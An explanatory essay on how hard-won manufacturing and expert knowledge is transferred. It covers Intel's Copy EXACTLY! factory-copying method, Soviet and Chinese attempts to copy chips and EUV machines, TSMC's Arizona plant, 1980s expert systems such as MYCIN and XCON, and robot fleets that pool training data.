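Intel called the new method Copy EXACTLY! and developed it for its 0.5-micron process in the 1990s. A new factory had to copy everything that might affect the process or how people ran it, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. The only exceptions were things physically impossible to copy, such as the American mains voltage in Europe, and changes with an overwhelming competitive benefit. Some engineers argued that a pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line would be fine as long as the pressure was the same. Intel rejected this because the two set-ups might behave differently as they aged or while the pressure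 was changing.

Engineers then compared the two factories at four levels. They started with the inputs to each machine, such as gas flows and temperatures, then compared the result of each step, such as the thickness of a film, then small test structures on the wafer, and lastly the finished chips. If the factories differed at any level, the engineers had to find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting something else. Turning up the heat, for example, might bring a film back to the right thickness but also change a property that nobody was measuring.

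This helped when a subtle fault appeared in the metal lines of the 0.5-micron chips. Since almost everything was the same as in the original factory, the engineers only had to check the permitted exceptions and look for copying mistakes. They soon found two possible causes, and within a week an experiment had traced the fault to a typing error in a recipe.

The first two factories to receive a process this way had the same yields as the development line, and all three then improved together. By the time of the 0.25-micron process, new factories routinely matched the old ones from the first test wafer.

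| Process | Method | How yields compared |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 micron | Match the output | One new factory close; two existing factories months behind |
| 0.8 micron | Match the output | About a year to draw level |
| 0.5 micron | Copy EXACTLY! | Two new factories level from the start |
| 0.25 micron | Copy EXACTLY! | Level from the first test wafer |

These are Intel's own results, and there was no comparison group. Intel had also trained its staff in statistical quality control after studying Japanese factories, which might explain some of the improvement. But Barrett says this training had already transformed manufacturing by about 1990, and the trouble with the 0.8-micron process seems to have come around that time or later, so better quality control within each factory was apparently not enough to make transfers work.

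### Changing one detail

Identical factories stay identical only if nobody changes one of them alone. Fong followed a proposal for a small change through Intel's approval process. The furnaces that heat the wafers had a rack that could hold the next batch, so the furnaces didn't have to stand idle between batches. Intel wanted to start using the rack in its newest process.

Anyone who wanted to change something had to write a "white paper" explaining the change, its risks and how to test it. Engineers from the same specialty at every factory decided whether to sponsor it. If the change affected the wafers' surroundings, reliability specialists also had to review it. A control board then checked the plans for testing and introducing the change. Intel reviewed more than 75 of these papers a week.

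The furnace engineers wanted to classify their change as minor, which would have saved a week. A board member objected that the wafers would wait in an open rack instead of a box and might collect dust. He thought this unlikely but wanted to see data. Intel had used the racks for two generations of chips, but nobody had recorded data on whether wafers collected dust in them. The engineers counted particles and found slightly more on the wafers from the rack, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another engineer then worried that heat from the furnace might make an oxide layer grow on the waiting wafers. A comparison of 13 wafers in the rack with 12 in a box showed no growth, and the board approved the change.

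For two generations, Intel's factories relied on a practice that nobody could have justified with data. The engineers learned whether the rack was clean only because someone wanted to make a change and had to run an experiment first. Intel's white papers presumably grew into a large record of which details matter, but the factories could make good chips long before that record was complete.

### Capability without understanding

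According to Fong, Copy EXACTLY! relies on the principle that "identical systems operating with identical inputs will produce identical outputs". A copy that includes everything must include whatever makes the process work, so nobody needs to know what that is. Nelson and Winter expected copying a routine to be costly and imperfect even within one firm. Intel got close to a perfect copy, but only by giving up a lot, including every local improvement that a good engineer might have made.

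The method requires a working original, so it would not have helped the Fogbank team, whose old plant had closed. It also preserves mistakes. Intel did not use it to develop new processes, where engineers have to try things nobody has done before.

Intel used more than documents in its successful transfers. Engineers from both factories inspected both production lines and wrote reports on every difference they found. Joint teams met every week, and technicians still had to learn their jobs. When Intel finally introduced the furnace racks at the factory Fong studied, each shift had several technicians who had used them before, which he credits for the smooth change.

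### Soviet copies of American chips

The Soviet Union tried to copy American chips without being able to inspect the factories that made them. In the early 1960s, a Soviet engineer named Boris Malin came back from a year in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits on sale. According to CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits*, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics told Malin and his colleagues to copy it exactly within three months.

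The engineers could take off the cover and trace the circuit under a microscope, but they learned little from this about how to make it. They worked out that the process had more than 300 operations, all of which they would have to master from scratch. A team of 250 took three years to set up pilot production, and full production began only in 1969, about seven years after Texas Instruments had started. The Soviets had to invent much of the process for making the chip they were copying, whereas Intel reproduced its chips by copying the process itself.

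Later the Soviet Union acquired the machines as well, often through front companies. In one year in the early 1970s it obtained 99 diffusion furnaces and 30 machines for growing silicon crystals. By the early 1980s it had more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment. Zelenograd, the Soviet counterpart to Silicon Valley, was equipped "literally from scratch" with Western technology, according to a CIA document.

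The equipment did help. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet lag in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. But the lag never disappeared, and Asia Times puts it at 7–10 years by the late 1980s.

Soviet chip-makers stayed behind partly because the American chips they were copying kept being replaced by newer ones. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) found that Soviet versions of American microprocessors came out four to seven years after the originals. If a manufacturer starts copying each product when it goes on sale and takes five years, it will always be five years behind, however competent its engineers are. Memory chips were quadrupling in capacity with each generation, so the same lag in years meant a growing gap in what the chips could do. Gustafson's *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (1981), a RAND Corporation study,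 makes a similar point about computers, which were obsolete long before the Soviets had finished copying them.

Poor materials also mattered. A Japanese firm built the Soviets a factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, an older technology that stored data on magnetic wires, and supplied enough documentation to build more factories like it. The plant could make 120 million bits a year but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5 percent of capacity. The CIA's report attributes this to the low quality of Soviet metals. Tacit knowledge may still have played a part, since experienced staff might have found ways to cope with worse metal. The Japanese firm also stopped making this kind of memory the year it handed over the plant, so the Soviets may soon have had no working original to compare theirs with.

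The CIA also blames incentives and organization. Managers had to meet quotas, often at the expense of quality, and gained little by taking a risk on new technology. Separate institutes designed products that factories sometimes couldn't make without a redesign. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had already done. The last two are problems of dispersed knowledge, and most of that knowledge could have been written down if the system had let people share it.

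Low output made all of this worse, because a factory learns which steps are ruining its chips by making a lot of chips. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The low end of that range would be about 60,000 chips, or 3,000 of each of the 20 Soviet types the CIA had identified, if production was divided evenly. A step that ruined 0.1 percent of one type would spoil only three chips, which hardly anyone would notice.

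Gustafson thinks unwritten skills were important. He describes know-how in design, assembly and quality control as "half science and half art" and says that people learn it best through something like an apprenticeship. But he considers the Soviet system itself the main barrier, and notes that Soviet industries that were already strong, such as welding and heavy electrical equipment, learned quickly from foreign technology. This suggests that tacit knowledge explains much of why the first chip took seven years instead of three months, but less of why the lag lasted until the end of the Soviet Union, since better access to American engineers would not have improved the metal or given managers a reason to take risks.

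### Experts who travel

Two statistical studies suggest that moving knowledge is also slow in companies without these handicaps. For *Knowledge transfer and the limits to profitability*, Weber and Von Hippel (2001) interviewed 37 industry experts and collected 69 cases of solved factory problems. From these they drew a random sample of 398 occasions on which chip makers and their suppliers worked together or could have. The owner of a problem decided who would work on it and where, and in 68 of the 69 cases the owner was the chip maker.

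In a later paper with the same title, Weber (2002) concluded that slow transfer of knowledge was limiting the industry's profits. Solving a problem often requires both the chip maker's knowledge of its process and the supplier's knowledge of its machine. Neither can pass on what it knows fast enough to prevent large losses, so one side's experts travel to the other's site. This limits the losses but leaves the industry short of experts, much as the laser's inventor lost a year of his own work to travel. Weber proposed tools for diagnosing and repairing machines over the internet. Every case in the study was a problem that someone had solved, so the study can't show how often expert visits fail.

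*Learning, Knowledge Transfer, and Technology Implementation Performance* examines how long companies take to build a memory-chip plant and bring it into full operation. Companies with more experience were faster, and so were those that built after the industry had gained experience. The second result suggests that some of the knowledge spreads between competitors, perhaps through suppliers and people who change jobs. Plants in a foreign country took longer, as did those using the newest technology. But permits and unfamiliar building contractors could also slow a foreign project, so some of the extra time may be unrelated to knowledge of chips.

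### TSMC in Arizona

In 2020 the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC announced a factory in Arizona that would use close to the newest technology. It planned to start full production in 2024 but postponed this to 2025. According to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan* (2024), the company couldn't find enough skilled people to install its equipment and had problems with safety and management. TSMC sent experienced staff from Taiwan and trained American recruits there.

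Some commentators saw the delay as a problem of tacit knowledge. DevelopSense's *Tacit Knowledge Transfer Makes the News* quotes a 2023 column in which John Naughton compared TSMC's difficulties with those of the physicists who couldn't build Collins's laser from published articles.

A year later the process was working well. Trial production began in April 2024, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona achieves production yields similar to those at its fabs* reports that yields reached the level of TSMC's plant in Tainan. That October, the head of TSMC's American business said yields were 4 percent better than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*. The figure is the company's own, and the plant had not yet started full production. Still, it suggests that TSMC left nothing essential behind in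 Taiwan. Naughton may have been right about what the transfer required, since TSMC moved people as well as documents. The long delay came mainly from building and equipping the factory.

TSMC's first Arizona factory was contributing to profits by July 2026, as Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. Arizona now supplies Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). TSMC broke ground on a fifth factory on December 4, 2026. The second should begin volume production of more advanced 3-nanometer chips in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

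By then, Taiwan will have been making the next generation of chips, at 2 nanometers, for at least a year and a half. TrendForce dates the start of high-volume production there to late 2025. Workers in Arizona can run a process that people in Taiwan developed. Developing the next process takes different skills, and good yields in Arizona are not evidence that those skills have moved there.

### China's EUV prototype

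The most advanced chips require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and American pressure has kept it from selling any to China. China is trying to acquire the technology, which ASML doesn't want to share. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

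TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) summarizes a December 2025 Reuters report that China had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers working under false names reverse-engineered ASML's machines, and Reuters' sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without them. A recruitment drive that began in 2019 had offered overseas experts signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. One recruit was Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology.

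The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. It contained parts from older ASML machines, and its main weakness was the optics, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. This is roughly what one would expect if the knowledge is dispersed. Engineers from ASML could bring what they knew about the light source and how the parts fit together, but they had probably never needed to know how Zeiss polishes its mirrors.

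The government aimed to make chips with the prototype by 2028, though the sources thought 2030 more realistic. James (2026) reported in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that the prototype still had not made any chips as of August 2026. In October, Jo (2026) reported new Chinese claims of progress in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Low and colleagues expect commercial-scale EUV machines only in the late 2030s.

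China is further along with the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a state-owned company was mass-producing an advanced version, with about five planned for that year and roughly 20 for 2027. James puts ASML's output at 130 a year. Optics are a problem even for DUV machines, and the leading Chinese one uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to a Financial Times report that Stanciuc (2026) describes in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*.

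### What the successful transfers had

| Transfer | What the receiver had to work from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, matching the output | A running factory and its staff | Equal yields after as much as a year |
| Intel, Copy EXACTLY! | A running factory and its staff | Equal yields from the start |
| Soviet SN-51 | The finished chip | Production after about seven years |
| Yerevan memory plant | New equipment and full documentation | Less than 5 percent of planned output |
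| TSMC Arizona | A running factory and its staff | Late start, then equal yields within six months of trial production |
| Chinese EUV prototype | Some former staff and old parts | Light, but no chips as of August 2026 |

Each clearly successful transfer took place within a single company, where the receiving team could inspect a running factory and question its staff. Such a company also has the money, the right suppliers and a strong incentive to make the transfer work, so it's impossible to tell from these cases which advantage matters most.

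In Intel's early transfers, the receiving factories had nearly every advantage but still lost months because their engineers changed parts of the process they didn't fully understand. The Yerevan plant had a willing seller, new machines and extensive instructions, but it failed anyway, apparently because of its metal. Access to people who know the process seems necessary in most cases, but it isn't enough if the factory alters the process or can't get the materials it was designed for.

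## Writing down experts' rules in the expert systems of the 1980s

Every clear success in moving a chip process relied on people who already knew it, but such people eventually retire. In the mid-1980s the Campbell Soup Company was about to lose Aldo Cimino, a specialist in its cookers who had worked there for 44 years. Oravec recounts in *Canning Knowledge* that the company reportedly decided to replace him with a computer program instead of training apprentices. The 1985 program gauged how long to cook Campbell's products.

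An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying rules its builders obtained from experts. Companies, universities and armed forces put a lot of money into them in the 1980s and early 1990s. They hoped that eliciting these rules would make an expert's knowledge explicit, so that a company could copy it to every site and keep it after the expert had left.

### One rule, worked by hand

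Many of these programs followed the design of MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes MYCIN's two main parts, a knowledge base of medical rules and facts and an inference engine, the code that applies them. Because the two are separate, someone can correct a medical rule without rewriting the program.

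MYCIN grew to about 500 rules, according to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. Under Rule 36, if an unidentified organism from a patient's sample is Gram-negative (it doesn't hold a certain dye), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, which runs from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. A set of conditions counts as only as certain as its weakest member, and MYCIN scales the rule's own strength down to match. Suppose the doctor is certain about the dye and the shape but gives the oxygen result a certainty of 0.8. The support for *Bacteroides* is then

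min(1, 1, 0.8) × 0.6 = 0.48

If another rule, based on different evidence, supports *Bacteroides* with a strength of 0.5, it removes half of the remaining doubt:

1 − (1 − 0.48)(1 − 0.5) = 0.74

MYCIN worked backward from its goal. To identify an organism, it collected all the rules that could identify one and looked for the facts they required. If no other rule could supply a fact, the program prompted the doctor for it, and ignored the rule if the doctor didn't know. The doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind a question.

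Certainty factors look like probabilities, but *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN team's book about the project, acknowledges that they combine the strength of the evidence with the danger of leaving an infection untreated. The team would have preferred separate figures, but the specialists were unwilling or unable to be that precise. They never needed more than four or five levels of strength, and it made little difference whether a rule's certainty factor was 0.7 or 0.8.

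### Interviewing the expert

A knowledge engineer got rules from an expert and put them into a program. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the same book, the hardest part came at the start, when the engineer and the expert had to settle which concepts mattered and how they were related. The engineer knew much less about the subject than the expert, and the words an expert uses with a novice are probably not good enough for solving difficult problems.

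After that, the expert and the engineer worked in a cycle. The expert proposed a rule, and the engineer entered it and ran old cases to see whether it had spoiled any earlier results. If it had, they discussed the problem and changed the rules. If not, the expert tried new cases until something went wrong, and they started again.

The chapter shows a user entering a rule into the 1974 version of MYCIN. The user typed that an anaerobic Gram-negative rod from the blood, which had probably entered through the gut, "is probably a Bacteroides". The program asked for a certainty from 1 to 10, and the user entered 9, which turned the expert's "probably" into 0.9. The program then printed a reworded version of the rule for approval, with "Gram-negative rod" split into a stain and a shape.

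Some experts couldn't say how strong a piece of evidence was until they saw the strengths they had given to similar evidence, although the team had assumed they could write each rule without looking at the others. Experts also sometimes needed to understand how the program would use a rule, which the team had hoped would be unnecessary.

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, called this slow process the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. He had helped start DENDRAL, an earlier program that worked out the structure of molecules and owed its success to detailed knowledge of chemistry more than to any general method of reasoning. If a program is only as good as its specialist knowledge, progress depends on how fast people can get that knowledge out of experts and into a usable form, and faster computers do little to help.

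Interviews could still recover knowledge that nobody had written down. PUFF, a program that interpreted lung function tests, had 55 rules that no medical textbook of the time contained. Engineers had worked them out with one lung specialist, drawing partly on common medical knowledge and partly on the specialist's own. Experts can therefore state much of what they have never put into words, at least in a narrow field where the evidence consists of measurements.

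### MYCIN and the specialists

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979, Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each chose drugs for every patient based on the same written summary. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all ten prescriptions for each case without knowing that a computer had written any of them.

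| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 of 10 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 of 10 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 2 of 50 in total |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 of 10 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 of 10 |

MYCIN scored highest, but by only two ratings out of 80, so it is safer to say that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. The scores are low because the judges disagreed. For one patient, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the judges would have. The other four wanted a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable, so no prescription could have satisfied everyone.

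The written summaries also made the task easier for a program. One mentioned an important clue, purple spots on the patient's skin. Somebody had already examined the patient, noticed the spots and decided they were worth recording. A good doctor's tacit skill may lie largely in this kind of examination, which the test did not include.

The team had planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and it retired the knowledge base in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* attributes this to what the team had learned about how hard it was to introduce such a program into clinical practice, not to poor advice from MYCIN.

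### XCON at Digital Equipment

XCON, by contrast, went into daily use at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers order a computer from a wide choice of components, and some orders left out an essential part or combined parts that wouldn't work together. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which caused delays, and many attempts to automate the job had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote XCON, a rule-based program originally called R1. As McDermott (1981) explains in *R1*, it corrected and completed each order, then drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components should fit together. DEC's manufacturing staff used it regularly from January 1980.

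XCON arrived at DEC with about 750 rules, and the company soon found that the program needed maintenance. Polit, who worked at DEC, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that most of the engineers assigned to maintain it were not experts in AI, and none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take over. Like the physicists who couldn't build a laser from a circuit diagram, the engineers had every rule written down but still had to learn from the people who wrote them. DEC later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

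By then XCON had about 1,000 rules, and it reached 2,500 within a few more years. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports a total of 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about 12 changed rules every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

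Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON configured almost every DEC computer system and saved the company $25 million a year. The savings figure depends on a guess about what DEC would otherwise have spent on checking orders and correcting mistakes. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, so a fair estimate of the savings would have to subtract it.

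DEC's products had also become too complicated for one person to keep track of all the rules, so the developers divided the rules into modules to let each maintainer specialize. XCON centralized knowledge in the sense that it could configure an order without human help. But the knowledge needed to keep it correct was still spread among the people who understood DEC's products, and DEC had to keep consulting them.

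### Why the bottleneck was hard to widen

Some of the delay arose because experts, as Polanyi had described, can do more than they can tell. The rule format added to the delay, because an expert may be able to explain a decision well but not as a short list of conditions and a conclusion. Even MYCIN's builders abandoned this format for the final choice of drugs, where the program had to find a combination that satisfied many requirements at once.

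Experts could also state rules they didn't follow. MYCIN's main programmer, Edward Shortliffe, kept a working prototype so that the two physicians supplying the rules could see the consequences of what they had said at each meeting. A rule may sound right in conversation and then produce advice that its author would never give. Van Melle mentions that some experts felt writing rules had made their decisions more consistent. If so, they had not been following those rules consistently before, and the interviews changed their practice as well as recording it.

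Specialists also disagreed strongly with one another about how to formulate what they knew, as *Major Lessons from This Work* reports. Two doctors can work in the same hospital for years without agreeing on whether penicillin is enough to treat an infection, but a program has to give one recommendation. Its builders must choose one view or combine the two into a rule that neither doctor would have written.

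At DEC, the main trouble seems to have been that the company kept bringing out new components, rather than any of these difficulties. Much of what the technical editors knew was about which components worked together, and people can usually state and agree on such things. Hayek's argument about changing local circumstances applies here even though the knowledge wasn't tacit. A more skillful interviewer might help an expert describe a skill, but could not have solved the problem of a changing product range.

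### The Dreyfus brothers' objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in *Mind Over Machine* (1986) that writing down experts' rules misunderstood expertise. *Computer Chronicles Revisited 55* recounts a television program broadcast in early 1986 on which Hubert summarized the argument. He said that beginners follow rules, but people with experience recognize a situation as similar to one they have been in and do what worked then, without needing to analyze it.

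On this view, an expert who struggles to state a rule isn't using one stored in memory. When the interviewer presses, the expert falls back on rules learned as a student, which explains why people state rules they don't follow. Dreyfus made an exception for tasks that depend on calculation, where computers could do better than people. Otherwise he expected expert systems to perform only about 80 or 90 percent as well as experts, and he proposed calling them "competent systems".

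Gary Hendrix, the founder of the software company Symantec, answered him on the same program. He agreed there was some truth in this but said that finding the limits of machines was a different task from making useful products. Hendrix thus conceded most of the philosophical point. But competent advice may be all a company needs, especially if its only expert is about to leave.

In MYCIN's test, a list of rules produced prescriptions that other specialists liked at least as much as the Stanford specialists' own, however the Stanford specialists had reached theirs. MYCIN's builders claimed only that rules were sufficient for performance at this level, not that doctors think in rules. McDermott wrote that at each step R1 "simply recognizes what to do", with little need to search through alternatives. Rules can therefore produce something like recognition, but only of features that somebody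 thought to list.

Dreyfus was probably right about how most experts work, but this does not limit how well a program can perform. His figure of 80 or 90 percent looks too low for narrow tasks in which someone has already put the evidence into words. His objection is stronger for skills that consist mostly of noticing the evidence.

### What the rules held and what they left out

MYCIN's knowledge base on meningitis was more comprehensive than most physicians' knowledge. It combined the experience of several specialists with published case series and hundreds of medical records from three hospitals. MYCIN also checked every time for rare diseases that a doctor might overlook. It could apply this previously dispersed knowledge to a new patient without further input from the people who had supplied it.

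It lacked, above all, the reasons for its rules. It had to use the same format for a cause (streptomycin can make people deaf), a definition, a correlation (outbreaks of one kind of meningitis occur in crowded housing) and even a coincidence in one hospital's records. A specialist who knows why a rule holds has some idea of when it will stop holding. Some programs worked from basic principles, but Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, judged them usually too slow for large practical problems.

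Campbell's program had a different limitation, because it was built around the skill of individuals. Oravec contrasts this "canning" of experts with methods that draw on what people know collectively. If part of Cimino's success came from how he and the plant's other workers had adjusted to each other, interviews with him alone would have captured only his part in that adjustment. Unlike an apprentice, a program also can't learn on the job unless someone keeps updating it.

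### Cyc and common sense

Expert systems also needed facts so obvious that no specialist would think to mention them. MYCIN's builders had to add a rule that a male patient isn't pregnant. Without this rule, the program could ask needless questions about a man before it reached the condition that ruled them out.

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that such programs lacked. His staff entered statements in a formal language so that a program could draw conclusions from them. For example, given that every tree is a plant and that plants eventually die, it could conclude that trees die. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules. By 2017, after well over 1,000 person-years of work, Cyc contained about 24.5 million rules and other statements, roughly a hundred times that number.

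Lenat led the project until he died in 2023. He had hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough to learn the rest by reading, but it never stopped needing people to write statements by hand. This doesn't prove that writing down common sense is impossible, because a better formal language might have needed fewer statements.

Nearly everyone has common sense, so there was no shortage of people to ask, as there had been at Campbell. Collins's idea of mismatched saliences comes closer to explaining the difficulty. People don't notice that they rely on a fact about pregnancy or trees until a program makes a mistake because it lacks that fact, and each correction covers only the gap that someone happened to find.

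### Learning rules from examples

In *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980), Michalski and Chilausky had already tried an alternative to interviewing experts. They built two sets of rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 35 features, such as the month, the rainfall and the state of the leaves. They obtained one set by questioning a plant pathologist. A program called AQ11 derived the other from 290 cases with known diagnoses.

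AQ11 started with one case of a disease and looked for a general description that fitted that case but no case of any other disease. It set aside the cases this description covered, took one of those left over and repeated the process until every case of the disease had a rule. When the researchers tested both sets of rules on 340 other cases, AQ11's rules ranked the correct disease first in 332 (97.6 percent) and the pathologist's rules in 244 (71.8 percent).

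The comparison probably overstates AQ11's advantage somewhat, because the training and test cases came from the same collection. More rounds of testing and correction, like those MYCIN went through, might also have improved the pathologist's rules. AQ11 still needed people who knew soybeans to choose the features and supply the diagnoses.

Experts can provide examples of their decisions more easily than they can state rules. A pathologist who can't explain a diagnosis can still make one, and every recorded diagnosis contains some evidence of how that person decides. Nobody asks the expert for a rule, so it doesn't matter if they would have stated the wrong one. Learning from examples also resembles Dreyfus's account of expertise, in which people act on their experience of similar cases, so his objection to stated rules has much less force against it.

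Some of the old problems remain when a program learns from examples instead of written rules. If the eight judges of MYCIN had supplied the training cases, a program would have learned from four of them that penicillin alone was acceptable and from the other four that it wasn't. Examples also go out of date when conditions change, just as rules do, although collecting new ones may be easier than arranging more interviews.

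*Knowledge Engineering* lists several early programs that learned in this way, including one that found rules for playing poker and another that searched patients' records for plausible associations. It suggests that hospital files and repair logs could replace much of the interviewing. If such records already used the right terms, a program might skip the difficult first stage of settling on concepts. Using language models to infer experts' rules from their recorded work applies the same idea, but the models can use ordinary text that nobody has sorted into 35 features.

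## Pooling the experience of robot and vehicle fleets in one model

The soybean program learned from 290 cases that people had diagnosed and described for it. Robots can record their own examples as they work. In what engineers call fleet learning, a company with many robots trains one model on all their recordings.

Each robot starts with a copy of the same model. As it works, it records its camera images and other sensor readings, its actions, and usually whether the task succeeded. It sends these records to a central computer, which trains the model on everything the fleet has recorded. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to sensor readings. The computer then sends the new weights to every robot, and the robots continue working and recording.

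Each human apprentice has to learn from the beginning, while robots on a network can immediately share what each has recorded. Each new weapons designer took about five years to become useful. *Deep Learning for Robots*, a Google blog post (Levine, 2016), makes the same contrast between robots and children, who need about a year to grasp objects reliably and about four to learn more precise grasps.

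The model can learn from the combined hours of every robot in the fleet, so 14 robots that each practice for 214 hours give it about 3,000 hours of experience. Fourteen apprentices who practice for just as long each have only their own 214 hours and whatever they can tell each other. Unlike a new apprentice, who starts with no practice, a robot added to the fleet benefits from all 3,000 hours on its first day.

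Pooling helps most with rare events. Suppose a certain failure occurs about once every 10,000 hours. A robot that works 2,000 hours a year has an 18 percent chance of encountering it in a year (1 − e^(−0.2)), while a fleet of 100 such robots will encounter it about 20 times. How much a model learns from those 20 cases, scattered through 200,000 hours of ordinary work, depends on how engineers train it.

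### Google's grasping robots

The 3,000 hours come from an early experiment at Google, described in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016). Over two months, between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time made about 800,000 attempts to pick household and office objects out of bins. People only changed the objects and switched the system on. The robots checked whether each attempt had succeeded by measuring whether the gripper had closed completely, and by comparing pictures of the bin before and after they dropped whatever they were holding.

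The model learned to predict, from a camera image and a proposed movement of the gripper, how likely a grasp was to succeed. A robot used it to score 64 possible movements, looked for better ones close to the best of these, and started moving. It repeated this two to five times a second, so it could correct itself along the way. At first the arms moved at random and succeeded 10 to 30 percent of the time. Levine's blog post describes retraining the model every day, but the paper reports only four updates during the whole period.

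To see how much the data mattered, the researchers trained the model on different shares of it:

| Share of the data | Camera images | Failures in the first 30 grasps |
|---|---|---|
| First 12% | 182,249 | 47.5% |
| First 25% | 407,729 | 36.7% |
| First 50% | 900,162 | 25.0% |
| All | 2,898,410 | 17.5% |

A hand-designed program failed 50.8 percent of the time. The quantity of data doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the arms were running better versions of the model by the end, and the later recordings contained more successful grasps to learn from.

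The robots also learned a technique that nobody had programmed. They grasped hard objects from both sides, but they grasped soft ones, such as sponges, by pushing one finger into the middle. A person might do this for years without mentioning it to an interviewer.

The arms' cameras sat at slightly different angles and their grippers wore down differently, but the model still worked. The researchers didn't expect it to work on very different robots, or on shelves, since every training grasp had taken place on a flat surface. In a later version of the paper, Levine, Pastor Sampedro and colleagues (2017) added more than 900,000 grasps by eight robots of another type, and found that combining data from different robots made grasping more reliable.

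### Skills from another robot's data

Robotics laboratories have usually trained a separate model for each robot, and often for each task. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with over a million recorded movements by 22 types of robot. They trained their models on data from nine types of robot arm. To make the records comparable, they reduced each action to seven numbers, six for the position and angle of the robot's hand and one for its grip. The same seven numbers could still make two robots move quite differently.

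Across five settings with little data, the pooled model's average success rate was 50 percent higher than that of the laboratories' own models, and it beat them in four of the five. But for a Google robot that already had plenty of data, adding everyone else's cut a small model's success rate from 92 to 73 percent. A much larger model reached 91 percent. Models, like people in Hidalgo's account, can apparently hold only a limited amount of know-how, though engineers can raise a model's limit by making it larger.

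The best evidence that skill can pass from one type of robot to another comes from testing the Google robot on tasks that were missing from its own data but present in recordings of a different robot, the WidowX. A model trained without the other robots' data succeeded at these tasks 27.3 percent of the time, and a model trained on the pooled data succeeded 75.8 percent of the time. When the researchers left out the main set of WidowX recordings, success fell to 42.8 percent, so about two thirds of the gain seems to have depended on those recordings.

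### Ninety-six robots packing phones

In recent experiments, fleets have learned longer jobs. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model on the experience of 16 two-armed robots that restocked groceries, brewed tea and mixed cocktails, among other tasks. Some tasks took three to five minutes, and the model got a reward only for finishing. It reached an average success rate of 95 percent across eight tasks, usually after a few hours of learning on the job.

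*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger fleet of up to 96 robots. They learned to pack a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and a phone into a box and close it, a task that takes two to three minutes. People first demonstrated the task by remote control and corrected the robots' mistakes. After that the robots learned only from their own attempts, though people still marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the table.

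The first stages resemble an apprenticeship. Physical Intelligence (2025), a robotics company that trains its models in a similar way, compares the process to learning to assemble boxes from a teacher who shows you how, corrects you, and then leaves you to practice. Unlike an apprentice, each robot or vehicle in a fleet also improves from the practice of all the others.

The phone-packing robots learned to imitate only successful attempts, but failures determined which successes the model trained on most. When an attempt failed, the system took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end. It then searched the fleet's successes for the moments with the most similar camera images and joint positions, and gave the model extra training on what those robots had done next. A robot that jammed a charger could learn from another that had been in nearly the same position and got it in.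 With 16 robots, the success rate was 86.7 percent with this method, compared with 64.2 percent when the model trained on all successes equally.

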